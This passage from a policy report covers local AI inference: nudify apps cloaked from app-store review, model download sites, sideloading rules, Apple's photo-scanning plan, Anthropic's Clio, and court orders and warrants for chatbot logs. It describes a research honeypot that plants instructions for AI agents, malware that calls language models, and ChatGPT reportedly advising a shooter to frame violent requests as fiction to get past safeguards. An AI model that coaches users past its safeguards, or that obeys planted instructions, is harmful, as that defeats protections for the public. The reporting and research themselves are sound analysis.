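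The stores often acted only after outsiders found the apps. After the April report, Apple removed 15 apps and contacted the developers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026). In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Apple said it complied. In August, it removed an app called Kromix after Wired found advertisements for it that used fake images of female politicians. Apple had removed several others after Wired asked about them, according to Business Today's *Apple takes down AI ‘nudify’ app*.

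Some of the failures were in basic features such as search and age ratings. In April, typing "AI NS" into the App Store's search box produced the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but less direct terms still turned up such apps. Both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps. The App Store rated DreamFace, one of the apps in the January report, suitable for nine-year-olds, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Parental controls that depend on these ratings did not stop the test accounts from downloading nudify apps. When the companies later removed apps, the copies on the test phones still worked.

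App store review also fails when an app behaves differently for the reviewer than for other users. The European nonprofit AI Forensics found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that the apps checked the user's location, language and device identifier to determine what to display. For example, a user who installed an app after tapping a Facebook or Instagram advertisement for its deepfake features saw a web page for making explicit images, and paid through Apple's or Google's payment system. Someone who found the same app by searching the store might see only a pet-photo editor.

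AI Forensics found 27 of these apps on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. Google had removed most of them before Wired got in touch, and Apple removed 19 afterwards. At one point the operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the researchers traced the network to KeLing Technology Limited, a company in Hong Kong.

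Apple tightened its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Developers of apps that host users' content must now proactively prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Apple also restated its ban on apps that change after review. It said it had kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in the previous year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures cover all kinds of problems, so they don't measure the share of nudify apps that got through.

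The stores handled the payments here and could inspect each app, advantages they would lack against a local model. The hidden pages in the AI Forensics case came from websites, so somebody could also shut down the servers behind them. An app that runs an image model on the phone would need no server, and existing copies would keep working unless the vendor disabled them remotely.

### Download sites and payment companies

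When Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face, it said the site had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Staff can't examine that many models by hand before publication, so the site mostly restricts or removes them after someone complains. Publishers can make users log in and accept conditions before downloading a model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board.

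Removal is less effective when users have already saved copies. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, hosted thousands of small add-ons that each make a model draw a particular real person. It banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Payment companies also got Civitai to change its rules without any new law, and its card processor still dropped the site because it allowed other adult content. This pressure works only on businesses that need the revenue. A person who downloads free weights and runs them at home pays no one a card company could cut off. Apple and Google themselves handled payments for the nudify apps and took a share.

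### Where the vendors' control ends

Windows and macOS warn users about programs from unknown developers, but the computer's owner can override the warning. Linux has no single vendor to issue such warnings. Anyone can download the source code of llama.cpp and build it without a store account. Apple plans to require "very explicit user action" before an app can get access to all the files on a Mac, and says that AI agents make this kind of access riskier, but the owner will still decide whether to grant it.

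Even iPhone users can get around the App Store. Apple lets people use its Xcode programming software to install apps they have built themselves, free of charge. It also tells developers who dislike its rules that they can always use the web, and a modern browser can download a small model and run it inside a web page. On Android, the Termux app provides a Linux command line where llama.cpp runs much as it does on a computer.

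Phones have too little memory for the models that worry governments most. Even Qwen 3.6-27B, which runs on a gaming graphics card, would need about as much memory as a good phone has in total, and GLM-5.3 is far larger. Vendors therefore have the most control over devices that can only run weaker models, and almost none over the gaming computers and Linux servers that run stronger ones. Vendors can do more about fake nude images, because image models are much smaller than the best language models and schoolchildren who target their classmates are more likely to use an app than to set up a server. Stricter app stores could prevent a lot of this abuse, even though a determined adult could avoid them.

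### Europe opens phones while Google checks developers

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology platforms, has forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. Developers can also offer apps there from their own websites. In October 2026, Apple let more developers qualify to run alternative stores in the EU. Japan and Brazil now have alternative stores too.

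Apple still checks every app that Europeans install from outside the App Store, a process called notarization, but it applies only some of its guidelines. In the April 2026 version, the ban on hidden features covered notarized apps, but the bans on sexual material did not. An app that openly offered fake nudes outside the App Store would therefore not have broken those bans, though it might have broken the law. In February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub reached European iPhones through the alternative store AltStore PAL, and Apple said it did not approve of the app. Since October Apple has blocked apps that facilitate child exploitation from alternative stores as well as its own. It threatens removal only from the App Store for nonconsensual images of adults.

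Google, by contrast, has tightened its rules for Android, which has long let people install software from any source (known as sideloading). In 2025 it announced that developers outside its store would have to register their apps and give their legal name, address and other details. Some developers and users saw this as an attack on sideloading. Thurrott's *Google is Tweaking its Android Developer Verification Requirements* describes the exception for experienced users that followed.

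According to Google's *Android developer verification*, identity checks on app developers start on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in the rest of the world in 2027. At first the checks cover apps from participating stores, including Google Play and those of the phone makers HONOR and OPPO. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without proving their identity.

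Anyone else who wants an unregistered app must go through what Google calls the advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026). If users later switch the setting off, updates to unregistered apps fail too, as Android Authority reports. Users can avoid all of this by installing the app from a computer with ADB, a standard tool for Android programmers. The Android Developers Blog (2026) says the arrangement protects vulnerable users while leaving the choice open. The delay should help people whom a scammer is pressuring by phone to install an app, but it will hardly deter anyone who wants to run a local model.

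Developer verification resembles a cloud company's know-your-customer check. It can help investigators identify who published an app, but it does not establish what the app does. The makers of a program like PocketPal AI could register and keep distributing it. The cloaked deepfake apps reached users through Google Play, and the researchers connected them to a registered company, so anonymity does not explain how they got in. Verification might do more harm to volunteers who write privacy tools and have good reasons to stay anonymous.

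### Inspecting AI use on the device itself

Since people can avoid app stores, a government might ask phone and computer makers to have the operating system inspect a local model's prompts or outputs. Apple came close to doing something similar in August 2021, when it announced a plan to find child-abuse images in its users' photo collections.

Apple's software would have checked photos on the phone, but only those being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. It would have calculated a fingerprint of each photo using NeuralHash, which gives the same result after small changes such as resizing, and compared it with those of known abuse images listed by child-protection organisations. The phone would have attached the encrypted result to each upload, and Apple could have read the results only after about 30 matches in one account. An employee would have looked at the matching images and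 reported confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

Security researchers objected that a government could make Apple add other images to the list, such as political ones, and nobody outside could tell. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from an existing version of iOS and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such cases. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it said that scanning private photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to demands for broader surveillance.

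A system that inspected AI use would be harder to justify than Apple's. Apple was looking for copies of specific illegal images, but there is no list of all the harmful things a person might ask a model, so the device would need a classifier. Anthropic's biology cases show how seldom a request reveals the user's intent. Mistakes would also be far more common. If a billion people each made ten requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce a million false alarms a day. At Apple's estimated error rate, a billion accounts would have produced one wrongly flagged account in a thousand years.

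Apple's plan could check photos just before they were uploaded to its servers, but someone who uses a local model offline uploads nothing. The operating system could easily inspect requests to its own model, but with llama.cpp it would have to watch the program's memory or the screen. Linux users could remove the inspection software, so it would mostly reduce the privacy of people who had no reason to avoid it.

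Checks that don't report users to anyone have fared better. Apple's Communication Safety feature, announced alongside the photo plan, detects and blurs nude pictures that children send or receive. Apple released it in late 2021 after dropping a proposal to notify parents of younger children. A phone could similarly block apps from using its built-in image model to undress people in photos. This would protect teenagers from an impulsive decision but would not stop someone who installs another model.

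### Two phone companies and Nvidia's download site

Nearly every smartphone outside China depends on Apple's or Google's rules. Both companies also compete in AI, so they could use a rule against unsafe AI apps to keep out rivals. They can also treat powerful developers more gently than small ones. X users used Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Apple told senators that it had threatened to remove Grok from the App Store, but it removed neither Grok nor X, according to UA.News' *Apple Requires Developers to Remove Non-Consensual Sexual Images*. The threat may have achieved more than a ban would have, since X said in January that it would restrict such edits. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Apple made the threat in private and published no standard for when it would carry it out.

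Apple also decides where its own AI is available. In autumn 2026 it began letting any developer connect an app to its new assistant (Apple, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*), but the assistant was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU. iPhone owners there could get other companies' AI apps from more places than Americans could, but they couldn't use Apple's newest assistant on their phones.

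Hugging Face holds most of the power among download sites, and Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report citing two unnamed sources. The company expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' models and chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

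The main risk to competition is that Nvidia could favour its own chips in less visible ways, for example by making models easier to run on them. The deal's effect on misuse is less clear. Nvidia has more money than Hugging Face to spend on moderation, and because it depends on US export licences, it may be quicker to do what the US government asks. But Nvidia also profits when people buy hardware to run open-weight models, so it has little commercial reason to remove popular ones. If it did remove a model, users could turn to ModelScope, Alibaba's similar site in China, or share the files over BitTorrent.

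## What society stops seeing when AI use leaves provider servers

Hugging Face can count how often people download a model, but it doesn't learn what they do with it. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and knows which account sent it and when. These companies use the records to find misuse and sometimes publish summaries of them. Much of what the public knows about how people use AI comes from those summaries.

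### How Clio summarises conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' plans, so a host can't simply publish conversations, and it receives far too many for its staff to read. Anthropic built a system called Clio that has its own Claude models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which runs roughly like this:

1. Clio notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language, its length and what the user wanted. Claude writes the description of the request, with instructions to leave out private information.
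2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard statistical method then sorts them into groups.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks every summary and removes any that still contains private information.
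6. Clio arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Suppose a woman asks how to tell her employer, a village bakery, that she has multiple sclerosis. Claude might describe this as advice on disclosing an illness at work, and Clio would group it with similar requests. The analyst would see the group's title, summary and size, but not where she works.

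Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the company already knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries. These are the company's own tests, and they don't prove that Clio protects privacy. Clio produces free text, which makes it hard to apply the mathematical privacy guarantees that statisticians use for tables of numbers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

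When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it leaves out the size threshold and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a result back to an account. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way. They were all asking for search-engine keywords on one topic, but none of the individual conversations broke the rules. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections, to look for kinds of misuse it had not predicted. By comparing Clio's groups with its classifiers' decisions, Anthropic found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage a monster does.

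Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding a single extreme case. It also can't show what users do with an answer outside the chat.

### What the usage studies found

Anthropic uses the same kind of analysis for its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Earlier editions each covered about a week, such as 5 to 12 February for the March 2026 report. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that the share of personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

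The June report also covers how much people delegate. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat products, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, contains one human prompt. Work typical of better-paid occupations uses more computing. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens.

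Anthropic then linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. People early in their careers worried most about losing their jobs, while those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents are far from typical of US workers, since about 30% work in computing and mathematical jobs, which account for 4% of US employment.

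OpenAI's equivalent, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), classifies conversations automatically. OpenAI says the sample contained 1.5 million conversations. Nearly 80% of them involved practical guidance, information-seeking or writing, and a small share involved programming. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had used ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately men, but that gap had narrowed sharply, and use was growing faster in poorer countries.

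The two companies' customers clearly differ, so neither company's data would be a reliable guide to people who run models at home. Building web and mobile apps alone accounted for more than 10% of the Claude conversations that Tamkin and colleagues analysed.

### What researchers, economists and police lose

A host's staff can compare accounts and investigate if, for example, 50 of them send similar requests for keywords. Nobody can make that comparison when 50 people run the same requests on their own laptops, so a new scam may go unnoticed until it has victims. The host also loses the chance to see new uses while they are still rare and adjust its safeguards before they spread.

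The usage data that remain can mislead economists. When Revolut's 2,000 engineers write code with a model on the company's own servers, none of that work appears in the Economic Index. From the index alone, economists cannot tell whether engineers have moved to a private model or stopped using AI. If the heaviest professional users move first, hosted data will overrepresent uses such as recipes and homework, and AI will look less important to the economy than it is.

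When AI use moves to local hardware, police lose a source of evidence. A provider can hold the text of a conversation, the account's payment details and the internet addresses it used, even if the suspect has wiped his own computer. In a child-abuse case that became public in October 2025, a suspect told an undercover US agent which prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, and investigators obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records of the account. If he had used a local model, there would have been no company to serve with that warrant.

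Local use can still leave evidence. LM Studio, a popular desktop program for running models, saves conversations as files on the computer, and police who seize the machine may be able to read them. But they must first know whose machine to seize, and the owner can delete the files or encrypt the disk.

### How much use is already out of view

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had reached about a third by late 2025. By mid-2026 the share had passed half, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according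 to Mozilla. OpenRouter handles 25 trillion tokens a week, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

These figures track the growth of hosted open-weight models, not local inference, because every request goes from the customer through OpenRouter to a server that some company operates. Aubakirova and colleagues state that their data exclude locally hosted deployments. Even so, Mozilla said in its July announcement that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage", a figure that appears to come from OpenRouter. Mozilla was more careful in its September edition, which labels its chart of weekly requests "Routed traffic only".

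OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, while someone who just wants ChatGPT goes straight to OpenAI. More than half of the open-weight use in the study was role-play and storytelling, which suggests that people choose these models for different purposes. OpenRouter sorted about 0.25% of prompts by topic, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount, and the researchers never saw any conversations.

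Download counts have the opposite weakness, because they include local users but don't distinguish them from other users. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times from Hugging Face and Meta's Llama models 476 million times, @IT reports. Mozilla's chief technology officer put the site's users at 13 million, Tech.eu reports, which would mean about 72 Qwen downloads per user. Much of the total probably comes from automated systems that download the files again whenever a new server starts or a test runs. Yet a company can download a model once and use it for years, and the counts leave out copies that people pass to each other.

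Company surveys come closer to measuring local use, but they have not separated it from hosted use. In the survey that the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79% of developers who add AI to their software used open-weight models. That figure includes both developers who pay a host to run a model such as DeepSeek and those who run it themselves, so on its own it shows only that the share using their own hardware is between zero and 79%. SlashData reports that users of open models often struggle with deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs, which a hosted service would handle for them. Some of them must therefore run their own copies, though perhaps on rented machines. The cloud company Runpod has published a ranking of "self-hosted" models, but daily.dev notes that it uses logs of deployments on Runpod's own cloud.

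A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose someone's gaming card writes 100 tokens a second for an hour a day and, as an AI agent would, reads ten tokens for every one it writes. In a week it processes

100 × 3,600 seconds × 11 × 7 days ≈ 28 million tokens.

The table compares different numbers of such users with OpenRouter's and Google's traffic. Google said in October 2025 that its products processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 300 trillion a week.

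| People running a model locally for an hour a day | Tokens a week | Compared with OpenRouter | Compared with Google in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 trillion | 11% | 1% |
| 1 million | 28 trillion | 111% | 9% |
| 10 million | 277 trillion | 11 times as much | 92% |

Few people keep a graphics card busy for an hour every day, so one million is probably a high estimate for individuals. Companies may matter more. The payments company Stripe, which agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, handles 50 million calls a day with open-weight models it runs itself, according to @IT. If each call averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be 0.7 trillion tokens a week, and 36 such companies would match OpenRouter's volume.

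Google is only one of several large hosts and its traffic has probably grown, so a reasonable guess is that less than a tenth of all tokens were processed out of AI providers' view in late 2026. That guess could easily be several times too high or too low. Rules can also push AI use out of providers' view. @IT reports that after at least eight jurisdictions restricted hosted services, companies banned staff from using them but kept running the Chinese models' weights on their own systems.

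The share of tokens is a poor measure of harm. The Brexit campaign that Puri simulated would need at most 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of what OpenRouter handles in a week.

### Other ways to find out

A statistical office could learn a good deal by asking companies one more question, about where their AI models run. A survey would miss people who hide what they do and people who don't know whether an app sends their text to a server. Surveys also measure different things from logs. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research-related sessions. About a third were data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher in importance to their results. A survey of local users would provide only answers like the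 scientists', with no session logs to compare them with.

**Incident reports** start with the harm, so it doesn't matter where the model ran. The public AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases largely from news stories. But victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, and unnoticed harm goes unreported. Even Hugging Face could not at first tell which model was behind its July break-in. A California law signed in 2025 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a developer will rarely hear about an incident on a user's own machine.

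Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, set up a decoy server that looked easy to break into and hid instructions for language models in the text that intruders see. A person would ignore the instructions, but an AI agent might obey them and reveal itself. The researchers also timed the replies, since an agent answers faster than someone typing. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million attempts and identified 8 probable AI agents. Decoys catch agents that attack whatever they find, whether the model is hosted or local. They miss attackers who choose their targets, and a better agent may ignore the hidden text. Decoys usually don't reveal which model is behind an attack, so they measure AI attacks in general, not the share that comes from private machines.

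**Traces in malware.** In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found LAMEHUG, a program that asked a Qwen model on Hugging Face's servers for commands to run on a victim's computer. A month later the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through software for running models locally. In both cases analysts could read the prompts inside the file and name the model without help from any provider. They can easily misjudge what they find, though, and PromptLock turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. This method also fails when a criminal uses a local model to write ordinary code, because the finished program doesn't call a model or contain prompts.

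**Traces in content.** Statisticians can estimate how much AI-written text is in circulation from sudden changes in vocabulary. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that at least 13.5% of those from 2024 had been processed with a language model, because words such as "delves" had become far more common. The method detects both local and hosted use, but it gives only a minimum for a whole body of text and can't reliably show whether a particular author used AI. It will also get harder as models' word choices change and people adopt them. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns a host can add to its model's output, are less useful for local models because a user who runs the model can switch them off.

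**Statistics from devices.** An operating system could ask each computer whether it had run a language model that week and protect every answer with a coin toss. On heads, the computer reports the truth. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A computer that ran a model then says "yes" 75% of the time, and one that didn't says "yes" 25% of the time, so

true share = 2 × (share of "yes" reports − 25%).

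If 30% of computers report "yes", about 10% ran a model. No single report proves that a computer ran one, because computers that did are only three times as likely to report "yes" as those that didn't. That ratio stays the same whatever else the person reading the report knows. The technique is a form of differential privacy, and Apple already uses a version to learn which prompts are popular in its emoji generator, from customers who agree to share data.

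With a million computers, the estimate would be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points, more than enough to show whether local use was growing. It would be useless for detecting rare misuse. If ten of the million machines were writing malware, the margin of error would be nearly 200 times their share. People with something to hide would also decline to take part, and Linux has no single vendor to run the scheme.

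### How good the provider data was

How much society is losing is open to question, because providers have never published a full picture of how people use AI. The 2024 Clio study's results left out all business customers. The 2026 Economic Index reports include business requests sent directly to Anthropic's API, but not those that reach Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's safety investigations also exclude some trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain.

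The companies also decide what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that providers may hold back usage data that would serve the public because competitors could use it to learn about their customers. A provider would also have little reason to report, for example, that half its traffic was homework. Outsiders can study the published totals but can't check how the provider classified the underlying conversations. When Anthropic tested its safety classifiers with Clio, it treated another Claude model's ratings as the correct answers.

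Researchers can study some real conversations, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. The collection is skewed, with an unusually large number of requests to write prompts for image generators.

These objections are strong against the economic findings but weaker against the safety work. One company's customers were always a poor sample of the whole economy, and a well-designed survey could replace much of that data. But a host doesn't need a representative sample to notice that a set of accounts belongs to one spam operation, and none of the substitutes could have found that network from the accounts' behavior before the spam appeared.

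While most use still passes through them, hosts could answer part of the criticism by letting a university or regulator use a system like Clio to study its own questions and receive only summaries of conversations. Anthropic's example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so expense would not prevent this.

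## The privacy and civil-liberties case for running models locally

The records that help a host find a spam network also contain what millions of other customers asked about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles. People who run models at home have such records only if they choose to keep them.

*ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that many users treat a chatbot as "diary, therapist, and lawyer at once", but their conversations lack the legal privilege that protects what clients tell a real lawyer. Advocates of local models fear that a court may order a company to keep these conversations, that police or opponents in a lawsuit may obtain them, and that thieves may steal them. They also expect people to stop asking certain questions if they know somebody may be reading.

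### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. For more than four months, it kept the deleted chats of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order covered individual subscribers and most API customers, but not ChatGPT's business and university editions. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text.

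OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving output from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

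The newspaper also wanted to read conversations to look for users who got around its paywall. It first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and later for 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant ones, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and OpenAI complied. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that the smaller sample, OpenAI's removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs adequately protected users.

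The Times' lawyers can examine these chats only under controls that limit copying, and no leak has come to light. But removing names does not always hide who wrote a chat. If an employee of a village bakery asks how to disclose her multiple sclerosis, the chat could identify her to anyone who knows the village. *The Surveillance State*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, objects more broadly that the first order turned short-lived data into permanent files that the government could later search. As a party to the lawsuit, OpenAI has its own reasons to resist, but the court's order confirms that the company kept data users had deleted.

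### Warrants for chatbot records

The first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data came from a child-abuse case in which a suspect revealed his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the warrant properly narrow because it quoted specific prompts and replies that were very unlikely to match anyone else's.

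She worries more about "reverse" warrants, which investigators use to identify everyone who typed a particular question. A warrant for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza driver. Similar warrants for everyone whose phone had been near a crime scene came to make up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. OpenAI reported only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, but that was twice as many as in the previous six months.

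OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the content of conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for other account information. It may also disclose data without legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It notifies users of a demand before complying unless the law forbids doing so or the circumstances are exceptional.

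Chatbot records have appeared in court. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* cites a Washington Post investigation that found at least a dozen such cases. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man under investigation had given Claude information from his lawyers and used it to prepare possible defence arguments. The judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not protect the results, partly because nobody can have a lawyer-client relationship with a platform like Claude.

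Local inference would solve only part of this problem. It avoids sending confidential material to another company, which matters to lawyers. *Thinking Of Uploading Your Legal Papers To ChatGPT?* (Heron, 2026) describes a British tribunal's warning that putting client letters into ChatGPT breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. But a local model, like Claude, is not a lawyer, and the FBI found Heppner's documents on devices it had seized from him.

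### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching people, their homes or their belongings. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection did not cover records a person had given to a company, such as a bank or telephone company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held that people have "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in what they choose to tell a company or anyone else (Reason, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). Applied literally to modern services, this third-party doctrine would let police read anyone's stored email without a warrant.

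The court has since narrowed the doctrine. In 2018 it required a warrant for seven days of a phone's location records. It went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union around the time it was robbed. The court held that getting such data from Google is a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if the data covers only a short period. The official summary compares location history to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as private even when they are stored on a company's servers.

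*Chatrie* doesn't mention AI, but Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, derive two questions from it: how sensitive the data are, and whether the customer shared them because he wanted the company to see or use them. Conversations with an AI about illness or crime are clearly sensitive. The second question is harder, because users want the company's computers to process their messages but usually don't want its staff to read them. Courts have not yet settled whether they will treat AI chats like location records.

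The Stored Communications Act may already provide the same protection. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are "contents" of communications under the act, so police need a warrant to obtain them. The warrant in the child-abuse case cited the act, which suggests that federal investigators agree, though she acknowledges that an agent may have copied a standard form.

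A warrant requirement would not stop a newspaper's lawyers from demanding logs in a civil case, or a company from reporting a customer on its own initiative. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) argues that warrants alone no longer protect people enough from government surveillance.

Local inference avoids the third-party question because no outside company holds the user's conversations. Police who want them must search the owner's computer, which already requires a warrant in most circumstances. Similarly, Google now stores location history on users' own devices, so it has none to give police who ask who was near a crime scene.

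### Tumbler Ridge and the demand for more reporting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at a family home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. It decided the case did not meet that threshold, and banned the account.

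The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to strengthen its rules on contacting the police and to set up a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement.

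In September, Mother Jones published what it described as some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the chatbot described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and suggested presenting violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources, and Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist was still waiting for answers from OpenAI.

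This is the strongest case against moving everyone to local models, because a model on a private machine would have flagged nothing. Still, a report might not have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns, and another warning might have led to action or only to another visit.

Reporting more people also has drawbacks. Kommersant's *Нейросеть настучала шерифу* describes a Florida woman who told Claude in September 2026 that she was going to carry out a shooting at a sheriff's office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. Claude's safety system passed the messages to an Anthropic employee, who judged the threat real, and the company told the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony in Florida. She said she used Claude as a diary and had only been recording her thoughts. Florida's law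 on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so the same words typed into a local model would probably not have broken it.

Even a very accurate system would mostly report harmless people, because so few users plan an attack. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. Suppose 100 of them are planning a shooting, and that the company's classifiers and staff find 90 of these but wrongly report one in 100,000 of the rest. The police would receive about

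90 + 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,090 reports,

and fewer than one in 100 would concern a real plan. The numbers are invented, but the proportions explain why OpenAI waited for signs of an imminent attack. They also show what a lower threshold would mean for people who write violent fiction or describe dark moods to a chatbot.

### Stolen identity documents and unasked questions

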